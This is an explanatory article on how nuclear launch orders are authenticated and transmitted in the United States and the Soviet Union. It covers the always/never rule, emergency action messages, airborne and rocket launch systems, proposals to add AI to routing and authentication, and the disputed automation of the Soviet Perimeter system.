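# Automating the Transmission of Nuclear Launch Orders

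## How does a launch order get from a leader to a weapon?

A nuclear launch order is an instruction from a political leader to military crews to fire nuclear weapons. A chain of people and machines, called the transmission chain, puts the order into a standard form, shows that it is genuine, carries it to the crews and executes it. Machines already do much of this work. Automating the chain further would mean giving them more of it, so that orders travel faster, every crew carries them out in the same way, and nobody along the route is free to hesitate or interpret them.

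The American chain is the best documented, and it is being rebuilt. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising the wider system between 2025 and 2034. Rebuilding on that scale reopens the question of which steps to leave to people.

### NC3 and the always/never requirement

That wider system is nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define it as the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed and executable nuclear decisions. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, managing the forces and directing them. The transmission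 chain is part of force direction. Estimates of how many systems make up NC3 depend largely on what is counted as a system. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, gives a figure of up to 160, while the Congressional Research Service gives about 250.

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons. This policy dates from 1948, and the Department of Defense repeats it in *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), a directive on weapons safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. The defence secretary's role is less clear. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in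 *The Finger on the Button*, found some sources saying that the secretary confirms that the order came from the president. William Perry, a former secretary, says that the order can bypass the secretary and that the secretary has no authority to stop it.

The system must meet two demands, which insiders call the always/never rule. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Larsen applies the same rule to communications. A legitimate order must get through under all conditions, including after a nuclear attack (positive control), and no accident or impostor may ever cause a launch (negative control).

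The two halves conflict because a measure that serves one usually weakens the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer fails to act on a genuine order one time in a hundred, and acts on a false one equally often. If two such officers must agree, they will act on a false order only once in ten thousand times, but will fail to act on a genuine one about twice in a hundred. If either can act alone, a genuine order will fail only once in ten thousand times, but a false one will be carried out about twice in a hundred. Lewis and Tertrais, drawing on the political scientist Peter Feaver, describe the same trade-off among governments, where those that lean towards "always" accept looser controls. A state's choice depends on how urgently it thinks it may have to fire, and on its domestic politics, including how far its politicians and soldiers trust each other.

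### One order, step by step

According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a launch order begins in a conference call. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, an officer at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's main command post, convenes this formal decision conference. The president picks from a book of prepared strike plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase (the "football"). If there is time, the president can instead ask for a new plan, which Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, would draw up. Others on the call may argue with the president, who is free to ignore them.

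Before anyone acts on the choice, the president has to prove their identity, using a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new code each day. The duty officer in the command centre reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response from the card, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which certify that the person giving an instruction is entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock missiles and warheads. The biscuit holds only an authenticating code, so what people often call the president's "nuclear codes" cannot unlock a weapon.

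The duty officer's check formally has two outcomes, match or no match, but in practice it is also where a person has the most room to delay an order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if an order arrived with no crisis to explain it, the officers receiving it should ask for more information and bring in senior advisers. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. There would be far less time for any of this if missiles were already on their way.

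The command centre then converts the order into an emergency action message, the short coded order that goes to the crews. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the time to launch, codes that let the crews check that the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle's list of the contents does not include a reason for the strike. Knight-Boyle attributes the conversion to the centre as a whole, so it is unclear which parts the staff do and which the encryption equipment does. The staff may not change the order, and their job is to put the president's choice into a form that every crew will read identically.

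The message travels from the Pentagon over secure land lines and undersea cables, by satellite, and through aircraft that relay it by radio. Larsen explains that the routes are duplicated because each radio band has weaknesses. Some are easier to jam or fake, some work badly in the electrical disturbance after a nuclear burst, and seawater limits what a submerged submarine can receive. Machines do nearly all of the transmission, though people crew the relay aircraft. One of these, the E-6B Mercury, can pass orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, and can launch land-based missiles itself if the centres on the ground are out of action. Another aircraft, the E-4B, stands ready to take off within minutes and replace the Pentagon command post. The duplicate routes and backup aircraft serve the "always" half of the rule.

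The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the routine for receiving a launch order at Delta One, an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles that is now a museum. An alarm sounded and a coded message came over the speaker. Two officers checked that it was authentic and opened a small red safe that held two launch keys. They strapped themselves into their chairs, and the commander called out the code character by character while the deputy verified and repeated each one. Crews still open a locked safe in the current procedure. They take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message.

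This authentication establishes where the order came from and that nobody has altered it, but not whether it is wise or lawful. The officers compare the codes themselves, and if the codes match, the procedure requires them to proceed. They enter the number of the strike plan into the launch computers, which aim the missiles accordingly (in peacetime the missiles are aimed at open ocean). They then enter the unlocking codes and turn their keys together at the time stated in the message.

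The paired keys are an instance of the two-person rule, which applies throughout the nuclear force. The Department of Defense requires at least two cleared and knowledgeable people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Lewis and Tertrais note that the phrase covers different arrangements around the world. It can mean that the equipment takes two people to operate, that the law requires a second official to verify the order, or that launchers and warheads are under separate chains of command. The Minuteman keys are an example of the first arrangement. At Delta One, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both.

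Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, they cast one vote to launch. The missiles fly once any two crews have voted, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse. Voting is a clever answer to the always/never problem. If each officer errs one time in a hundred, independently of the rest, a genuine order stalls less than once in a million tries and a false one succeeds about once in ten million, which beats a single pair of officers on both counts. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so five crews who all receive the same convincing forgery are no better a safeguard than one.

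On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that fires the missiles. The launch reportedly takes four people: the captain and the officers in charge of navigation, missiles and launch control. A bomber crew needs an outside code to arm its weapons. In all three branches, the crew cannot act on its own because part of what it needs arrives only with the message. Accounts differ on what the message unlocks. Knight-Boyle writes that it unlocks both missiles and warheads. But according to War on the Rocks, on silo and submarine missiles the warhead's own coded lock, the permissive action link, is opened before the warhead is fitted, so the outside code would control only the launch.

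After the last key turns, people play no further part. At Delta One, explosive gas generators would have pushed the 80-ton doors off the silos, and the missiles would have launched one after another. No one can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

Other nuclear states divide the work differently. In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise firing, and two operators handle the message at every stage, as a defence minister confirmed in Hansard's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026). Yet British missiles have no permissive action links, which are locks that open only with a code. Gower, once the senior official for British NC3 policy, attributes this in *United Kingdom* (2019) to a "last resort" arrangement: each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to every missile submarine's commander, who opens it only after a long series of checks suggests that an attack has destroyed the government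 and its communications. A commander in that position could not get a code from London.

### Kinds of automation, and where the human stands

The best-described machines at the weapon end of this chain use rule-based automation, which means they follow fixed if-then instructions that engineers wrote in advance. A clear example is the "stronglink" in a warhead, a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the firing circuit until it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Any other pattern makes it lock up. Because the rule is so simple, engineers can estimate how likely it is to fail. The Department of Defense puts the chance that a natural signal such as lightning would unlock a stronglink at far less than one in a million.

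With machine learning, programmers instead supply examples and a training method. The program's behaviour comes from the training, so there is no written rule to inspect and no complete list of the inputs that would trigger a given response. A modest example, if someone built one for this chain, would be a program that had learned to pick the radio route most likely to get through jamming. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought it likely to arrive there within a decade. Strategic Command says it plans to use AI to speed up human decision-making, which happens before there is an order to send.

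Automated steps also differ in how much control a person keeps. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given step until somebody acts. For example, one of the two stronglinks in a modern American warhead opens only to a signal of human intent, which the weapon cannot store and a person must enter. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while somebody watches and can step in. The transmission chain has no clear example of this. The closest is in early warning, before any order is given, where automated displays report a possible attack and officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The other stronglink commonly takes its signal from a sensor that registers whether the warhead is following its expected flight path, long after the crew has finished. Some weapons also carry a device that automatically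 wrecks their critical parts if it detects tampering.

Cortino and Murphy describe the human in the loop as the authoritative and morally responsible decision-maker on lethal force. That description fits the president but not the missile officer, who is also in the loop because the missile stays in its silo until that officer turns a key. Apart from the duty to refuse an illegal order, which binds everyone in the armed forces, the officer has to judge only whether two sets of characters match, and a machine could make that comparison.

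## What has the United States already automated?

Since the 1960s the American armed forces have automated relaying a launch order, broadcasting it when the ground network is gone, carrying the launch command to the silos and loading the missiles' targets. Missile officers still compare the codes themselves. The automated systems all follow fixed rules. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that nuclear forces have used rule-based automation for decades, and that it tends to be reliable in predictable settings and poor in novel ones. Sending a fixed text to a fixed list of recipients is among the most predictable military tasks, which may be why some of this automation has caused so little argument.

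The United States automated early warning even sooner. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces automation in NC3 back to SAGE, an air-defence network of the 1950s whose computers turned radar data into live tracks of incoming bombers. By the 1970s, American satellites could automatically detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Computers in the transmission chain only have to deliver the message they are given, while warning computers have the harder task of telling a missile from clutter and can mistake one for the other.

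### Relaying the order

In the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, sent its orders by telephone and teletype. Operators handled the messages at each end, and staff worked out by hand which aircraft and missiles were ready. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which entered service in 1968, used a network of computers to do much of that work. Someone at a command post still wrote each message and started its transmission. The computers then copied the message and delivered it to the units on its distribution list, so it arrived sooner and with the same wording everywhere.

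Once a person had started a message, the network could reportedly keep sending it even if an attack then destroyed the command centre. A relay network can do this if each relay stores its own copy and passes it on, because the message can spread without the sender once the first few relays have it. This served the "always" half of the always/never rule by making an order much harder to interrupt. It also meant that the only human act in this part of the chain was starting the message. But the system could not originate an order, so it would have sent nothing if everyone at the command posts had died before sending one. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that case.

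The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the system still ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019. Old equipment is less exposed to some modern cyberattacks, as Hays notes, but the danger grows where engineers connect it to newer digital parts.

### Rockets and aircraft

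A ground network is of little use once an attack has cut its lines. By the end of the 1960s, the Air Force had two ways around this problem. One delivered the launch order to crews, and the other could launch missiles without the crews who normally controlled them.

The first, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, dates from 1963. Its rockets carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. The Air Force began with small rockets in Nebraska and in 1967 moved the transmitters to Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. A crew recorded the emergency action message and launched the rocket, which broadcast the recording from space to bombers, missile crews and command posts.

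The rockets' advantage was their height. At radio frequencies that travel in straight lines, a transmitter on an aircraft 10 kilometres up can reach receivers on the ground about 360 kilometres away before the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. At an illustrative height of 1,000 kilometres, the same transmitter would reach about 3,400 kilometres and cover more than eighty times the area. Without the rockets, an order to forces that had lost their ground links had to go by long-distance radio or from one aircraft to another, with operators passing it on. A rocket removed those intermediate steps by broadcasting the same recording to everyone within range.

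People still decided to launch the rocket and recorded its message, and the crews who heard it had to authenticate it before acting. Horowitz and colleagues list rockets that "beam launch codes down to missile silos" among the automated functions of nuclear command. Their evidence is two interviews with former Soviet officials, which do not show that the American system worked this way. The American rockets transmitted to crews. The Air Force retired them in 1991, when satellites could do much of the same work.

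Airborne launch control changed the human part of the chain more. A Minuteman missile normally receives its launch command by buried cable from an underground control centre. If an attack destroyed all five centres in a squadron, its 50 missiles might survive with nobody able to fire them. In 1967 the Air Force introduced the Airborne Launch Control System, which sends the command by radio from an aircraft to a receiver at the silo. The aircraft were part of Looking Glass, a mission that Hays describes as keeping an alternative command post in the air at all times. The E-6B Mercury now carries the launch equipment.

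The radio link replaced only a cable. The officers on the aircraft must still authenticate the order and act on it together. But fewer people have to cooperate, because the aircraft's launch crew has two officers, while a launch from the ground normally takes four officers in two crews. The aircraft also carries a general or admiral with a battle staff of about 20. According to Hays, if the command centres on the ground fail, this officer can direct nuclear operations under rules that remain classified. The public therefore knows very little about who may use the radio link and when.

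### Loading the targets

Aiming missiles was once among the slowest steps. To give an early Minuteman a new target, a team had to travel to the silo with the data on tape, and the job could take most of a day. In the 1970s, new equipment let crews send the data from their control centre, which took about half an hour per missile. The Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting consoles, which the Air Force installed in the mid-1990s, reportedly cut the time to reload targets to about ten seconds.

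That figure covers only the loading of data that planners have already prepared. People still have to choose the targets and work out the strike plan, and a faster console does not speed up the president's decision. The faster reload still matters because Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. With a half-hour reload, missiles could be launched only at targets they already held, but a ten-second reload leaves time for the president to pick a different plan while enemy missiles are in the air.

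It also changed the value of aiming missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, a practice that dates from a 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia not to target each other. With the new consoles, the practice barely reduces American readiness, but for the same reason it gives Russia very little protection against a deliberate attack. It still helps in one case, when a missile launches by accident and no one has loaded a target.

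The consoles also automated some clerical work. Crews had been monitoring several receivers and copying messages by hand, and the new equipment combined much of this work at one workstation. This reduced the chance of copying errors and made the routine more uniform across control centres. Crews still performed every step officially described as human control, from authentication to turning the keys.

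### What the current rebuilding adds

Most of the present modernisation improves the chain's links and leaves those last human steps in place. The most useful official inventory is Davis (2026), *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, an April 2026 statement to the Senate by the general who leads Air Force Global Strike Command. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, said that Global Strike Command is responsible for 68 percent of nuclear command and control systems, in written answers quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s, Deflects Questions on US Resumption of Nuclear Tests*.

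The Air Force has finished installing updated emergency communications terminals for the Minuteman force, and is already planning their replacement so that the missiles can use future satellites. Two other upgrades are on their way to units: a very-low-frequency radio receiver that works with new encryption standards, and equipment that lets B-52 bombers communicate beyond the horizon. All three directly affect transmission, but Davis describes them in terms of connection and resilience, and gives no indication that machines will take over any task from crews.

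Other programmes are funded but unfinished. Hays cites a $2.8 billion contract, awarded in July 2025, for the first two satellites of a new constellation, Evolved Strategic Satcom. The constellation is meant to replace, by the 2030s, the satellites that now carry protected nuclear communications. The Air Force has also awarded a $13 billion contract for aircraft to succeed the E-4B command post. It is also developing a digital network that does not depend on space, which would give orders another route if an enemy attacked the satellites.

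The software upgrade in Davis's list, the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, is harder to classify. It will merge older planning programs into one tool that several users can work on at once, and Davis says it also provides reliable communications for senior leaders. As he describes it, most of its functions come before the order, in planning and the leaders' discussions, despite the word "execution" in its name.

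These programmes may still make further automation easier. Unlike analogue equipment, digital equipment can measure the state of many links and switch between them without an operator. Congress has paid for the new satellites, whose open design, according to Hays, leaves room for machine learning and could later support communications that adapt to interference and software that spots anomalies by itself.

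Machine learning already seems to have one supporting role. Davis told the Senate that his command was using it to "sense, monitor, and defend against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks". He was discussing NC3, and his use of the present tense suggests that some of this is already running, but he names no program and does not say which networks it covers. Such a tool does not write or authenticate orders, but it could accidentally stop a launch order if it mistook the message for an attack and was allowed to block traffic. Davis does not say whether the software can do this or can only raise an alarm.

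### What officers want from AI

The public case for AI has come mostly from serving officers, and most of what they ask for concerns planning, warning and maintenance. In a November 2024 talk, General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, said he wanted AI to help him answer a president's request for options outside the prepared plans in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted help sorting intelligence and tracking the state of his forces. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports the talk, including Cotton's assurance that his headquarters would never house anything like the war-fighting computer in the film *WarGames*.

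Similar proposals exist for early warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, check and present sensor data. Better information might give a president more time, but the order would still travel down the same chain.

Maintenance is another common request, and probably the least contentious. At a conference in March 2025, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using past data to predict when communications systems would need repair. The Air Force similarly wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III missile maintenance records, which are now spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*.

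The clearest proposal for automating the transmission chain came at the same conference. Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans and requirements at Global Strike Command, wanted AI to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire the weapons. He argued that no human operator could do this in future, because signals would be going in a hundred directions and some of the routes would be compromised. Trevithick quotes him as saying that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. This seems to conflict with Shanahan's observation, in the same year, that no nuclear state seemed to intend to put AI directly into such systems. Both can be true if Neuman was describing what he wanted rather than a programme, and nothing in his remarks points to a contract or a date.

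A launch order may not need a program to choose its route, because the Pentagon, as Hays explains, sends an emergency action message over several kinds of link at the same time. If, to use invented numbers, five routes each had an even chance of getting through and failed independently, an order sent by all five would reach the crew about 97 times in 100. A program that chose a single route would have to find one that worked 97 percent of the time to do as well. A compromised route would not automatically produce a false launch either, since an altered message should fail the crew's authentication check. An enemy on the line could more easily delay the order or learn that it had gone out.

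A route-finder makes more sense as an addition to this practice. After an attack, the usual links might all be down, and software could look for others that no operator would think to try. Hays suggests that AI could notice jamming or damage, reroute traffic and restore the link faster than people could. It might also help before the order is given, with two-way traffic such as the president's conference call, which cannot simply go out on every channel.

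Hays is nevertheless wary of the idea, and an illustrative table in *On the Precipice* ranks possible uses of AI by risk. Monitoring the health of communications links counts as low risk. Rerouting them automatically counts as medium, because software that reconfigured the network might leave out someone who should be on it. Hays calls the result a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, in which a subordinate gets the final word without anyone having decided it, because the officials above that person have been disconnected. Automatic message routing is also rated medium because it could create bottlenecks or cut off a command post. The only uses ranked higher are ones such as executing a strike without human authorisation, or letting opaque software assess a threat and drive the decision to launch.

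AI could also enter the chain where messages are checked. The present check compares codes and gives a definite answer. Hays suggests that AI could strengthen authentication by looking for anomalies, for instance in how a message arrived or in the condition of the equipment. A learned program would give only an estimate of likelihood, so somebody would have to decide in advance what should happen when the codes match but the program flags the message as unusual. A program that can stop the message may block a genuine order, while one that can only warn the crew gives them a new reason to hesitate. Permissive action links, the coded locks on the weapons, slow the process on purpose, and Hays also worries that software built to optimise it might remove that safety delay.

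Some of the necessary technology is further along outside the nuclear forces. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI and self-repairing networks to shorten the time between detecting a conventional target and firing at it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing software agents that defend networks on their own. Hays notes that the Air Force system has no formal place in nuclear operations, although its tools could be useful there. Before it could be given a formal role, it would presumably have to pass the certification that existing nuclear communications satellites have passed. That process is meant to show that a system does exactly what its designers intended and adds no ambiguity of its own, which is hard to show for a program that has learned its behaviour from examples. The detailed certification rules are classified, so outsiders cannot tell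 how they would apply.

More recent statements have not settled how far automation will go. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Correll spoke at Strategic Command's symposium in the summer of 2026 about modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as separate parts of a wider effort, so the remark does not establish that AI is going into the transmission chain. In January, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

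The officers' assurances about human control are firmer on the decision to use nuclear weapons than on the steps that follow. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the 2025 conference that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. A machine could run every later step without breaking that promise. Cotton went further in written Senate testimony that March, quoted by Hays, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That promise covers the transmission chain but doesn't specify which actions are critical. If choosing a route is one of them, a person would have to approve a choice that, by Neuman's account, no person can judge. Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right", which is close to the missile officer's current job.

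## What did the Soviet Union automate, and why?

Soviet engineers automated the delivery of launch orders, as the Americans did. They then built a system, Perimeter, to send a launch order after an attack had killed the people authorized to give it. The men who worked on Perimeter disagree about whether it could launch missiles without a human decision. Few Soviet documents about it are public, so most of the evidence comes from interviews that retired officers and designers gave after the Cold War. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected many of these interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon.

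### Sending the order

In the 1960s the Soviet Union had little to gain from sending launch orders quickly, because its missiles took hours to prepare. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on the Soviet military's General Staff, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that fuelling a missile and fitting its warhead took five to six hours. By 1970 newer missiles could be ready in a minute or two, so a delay in passing on the order mattered far more.

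From 1967 a network called Signal let headquarters send missile units an order from a fixed list, though people still did part of the work. Later equipment was much faster. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. He told Hines and colleagues that a decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the country. By his figures, radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. If the leaders took ten of those minutes to decide and the missiles needed another 60 seconds, the force could launch with almost three minutes to spare. Korobushin gave no test results for this equipment, which he had been in charge of.

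Danilevich said the automated orders went out over many telephone and radio channels at once. Several command centres could send them, including those of the General Staff, the missile force, the bombers and the navy.

The Soviet network also contained a check on the leader that the American chain lacks. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Soviet and Russian practice, the leader first had to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the links so that a launch order could travel along them. Even then, the equipment accepted a launch order only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader would have needed the command post to generate that signal by hand, which required orders from the defence minister as well. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no public information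 on the subject, and the main sources are the American researcher Bruce Blair and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter. The chapter therefore can't independently confirm either man's account.

Soviet designers also found a way to launch missiles without their crews. The chapter describes silo missiles that could launch automatically on a radio signal from a rocket passing overhead, without any action by the regiment's duty officers. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, says that mobile missiles on trucks could be launched this way too. Some accounts say the General Staff could fire missiles by remote control more generally, but Blair and the chapter describe crewless launch only through these emergency rockets. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel whose account is summarised on the Russian Defense Policy blog page *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*,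 says that in the ordinary network crews see a launch order light up on a panel and then turn their keys. The General Staff's strongest control over the crews was that it kept the codes that unlocked their missiles.

### Perimeter, step by step

The network still needed somebody in Moscow to start it. Almost everyone Hines and colleagues interviewed had believed the United States was preparing a first strike, as Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Command centres would have been among the first targets. Missile submarines were not a reliable fallback, at least early on. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines (1995) in an interview for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that in the 1960s an attack was too likely to cut their communications. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states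 are most willing to accept risky automation when they doubt their forces could retaliate after an attack, and the Soviet Union had such doubts.

Yarynich gave the best-known description of Perimeter to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who published it as *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Perimeter was normally off, and someone in authority first had to switch it on in a crisis. In Blair's version, the General Staff did this by sending a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message carried part of the unlocking codes, so the bunker could not send a valid launch order without it. The chapter adds that the country's leader had to authorise this kind of retaliation beforehand.

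Machines handled the next few steps. Sensors monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions. Witnesses differ on what the sensors measured, but their combined lists include light, radiation, air pressure and ground shaking. Using several kinds of sensor helps distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, which shakes the ground without producing a flash. If the sensors registered an attack, the equipment tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked.

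If they did, a waiting period followed, probably of between 15 minutes and an hour. If it passed without further signs of attack, Perimeter switched itself off, on the assumption that somebody was still alive to give orders. The chapter says the Soviet Union rejected an earlier design that, once somebody had activated it, would have launched the rockets unless a stop order arrived within a set time. Under that design, silence from Moscow would have started the retaliation, even if the cause was a broken transmitter.

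If the links were dead, the equipment passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, skipping every rank in between. In Yarynich's account, these officers' decision whether to fire was the second and last human step. The duty crew was a small team according to Blair, and three officers according to other accounts.

Everything after their decision was automatic. The bunker sent the launch order through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. There, command rockets recorded the order and launched themselves. Like the American emergency rockets of the 1960s, they carried transmitters instead of warheads. Korobushin said their silos could withstand more than twice the pressure ordinary Soviet silos were built for. The rockets would broadcast the order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Unlike the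 American rockets, which sent orders to crews, they could send them directly to the missiles.

The Soviet Union tested much of this system on 13 November 1984. American intelligence saw what looked like two routine missile launches, 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the General Staff had sent the activating message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to Kamchatka on the Pacific coast. The test showed that the radio links worked from end to end, but it could not show how the sensors would behave in a nuclear attack. Blair does not say whether a person or a machine released the order at the station.

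### Did a person have to agree?

Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a 2012 West Hawaii Today article on Yarynich, which calls the system "partially automatic". Five men with inside knowledge have described how automatic it was.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin (December 1992) | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | In place; once switched on, sensors would fire the command rockets and nobody need press a button |
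| Danilevich (December 1992) | Adviser to the chiefs of the General Staff | Command rockets built; automatic trigger considered and rejected as too dangerous |
| Vitalii Kataev (June 1993) | Communist Party adviser on strategic arms | A leader releases a lock, then sensors fire the rockets; operational by the early 1980s |
| Viktor Surikov (September 1993) | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Designed the sensor trigger himself; the military rejected it |
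| Yarynich (2009) | Rocket Forces colonel who worked on Perimeter | In service; sensors and link checks pass the decision to officers in a bunker |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other most directly. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that two of his superiors had approved the trigger, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Korobushin had advised Akhromeev to reject it, yet nine months before Surikov's interview he told the same interviewer that the trigger existed.

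Surikov is more believable than Korobushin. He had no obvious reason to say that his own design had failed, whereas Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate. When Hines asked about an American directive that suggested striking Soviet leaders early in a war, Korobushin brought up the system to argue that such a strike would have been "futile". The dates also fit Surikov's account. Akhromeev took over the General Staff in September 1984, so he could have rejected the trigger while the rockets were in their final tests and let the rest of Perimeter enter service a few months later.

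Kataev's evidence is weaker than it first appears. Writers often quote him as saying that Dead Hand was "definitely operational", but Hines had asked him whether the missiles were operational. Kataev had just explained that they could be launched either by an ordinary command from the centre or by a sensor trigger, which he called Dead Hand. He clearly believed the trigger existed, but "definitely operational" may refer only to the missiles.

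Danilevich's account is ambiguous. He first described a missile that would launch after seismic sensors detected a massive strike, and said the Americans had the same thing. When Hines objected that in the American system someone had to push a button, Danilevich replied, "Yes, that's right." He later said the General Staff had rejected the automatic version because it could start a war by accident, but the recording is unclear at the point where he says whether anyone built it.

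Most of these accounts are consistent if the witnesses were describing two different systems. The blog Sovietologist (2009) quotes the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, who uses the name Dead Hand only for a fully automatic system, proposed in the mid-1980s, that the Soviet Union never built. On this view, Perimeter automated only the delegation of authority to a protected command centre. That agrees with Surikov, Yarynich and the end of Danilevich's interview, but it doesn't explain Korobushin's account or part of Kataev's. The view is probably right, but the question isn't settled. Burr and Savranskaya note that the historian Steven Zaloga wrote in 2002 that the automatic trigger had become operational, and they cite Blair for the same claim in 2003.

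Any people in the bunker may have had little to decide. In 1993 Blair wrote that the team was there to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which sounds more like operating equipment than judging whether to retaliate. Thompson imagines an officer who has ample evidence that his country has been destroyed, a checklist in front of him, and years of training in following checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

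### A way to let leaders wait

The Soviet Union kept its doomsday machine, Perimeter, secret, even though a weapon cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Thompson asked his Soviet sources why. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), he accepts two ordinary explanations, that the Soviet Union was secretive by habit and that it feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. He finds a third reason more interesting, that the Soviets also built Perimeter "to deter themselves". Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of his sources, Alexander Zheleznyakov, as saying that it was there "to cool down all these hotheads". If retaliation was certain whatever happened in Moscow, nobody had to fire on an uncertain warning, and only the Soviet leadership needed to know about Perimeter for this to work.

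A leader may be more willing to wait out an uncertain warning if a retaliatory strike is likely to go ahead even after the leader is dead. Suppose the warning is genuine with probability *p*, and the strike would still go ahead with probability *s*. Firing at once starts a war by mistake with probability 1 − *p*, while waiting means that the country fails to retaliate with probability *p*(1 − *s*). If the leader considers these two outcomes equally bad, firing at once looks better when *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *s*). That threshold is about 53 percent when *s* is 10 percent and about 91 percent when *s* is 90 percent. These values of *s* are invented, but a higher *s* raises the threshold for any leader who cares about both outcomes.

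There is some evidence that Soviet leaders wanted this kind of relief. Igor Illarionov, a long-serving aide to the defence minister Dmitrii Ustinov, told Hines that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted to take personal responsibility for firing before enemy warheads landed. Calling a meeting of senior officials to share the decision would have taken hours. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev's hand shook during a 1972 exercise when he had to press a button that launched missiles with dummy warheads, and he asked several times whether it was really only an exercise. False alarms were also a danger. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong.

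None of this shows that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to relieve its leaders. The claim comes from people looking back after more than twenty years, one of whom had helped build the system. Soviet planning is also evidence against it. Korobushin said that all the calculations behind the missile force assumed a launch before the enemy's warheads arrived, which is the hurried decision that Perimeter supposedly made unnecessary. The Soviet Union kept that option and continued to improve it, so Perimeter at most gave a hesitant leader an alternative.

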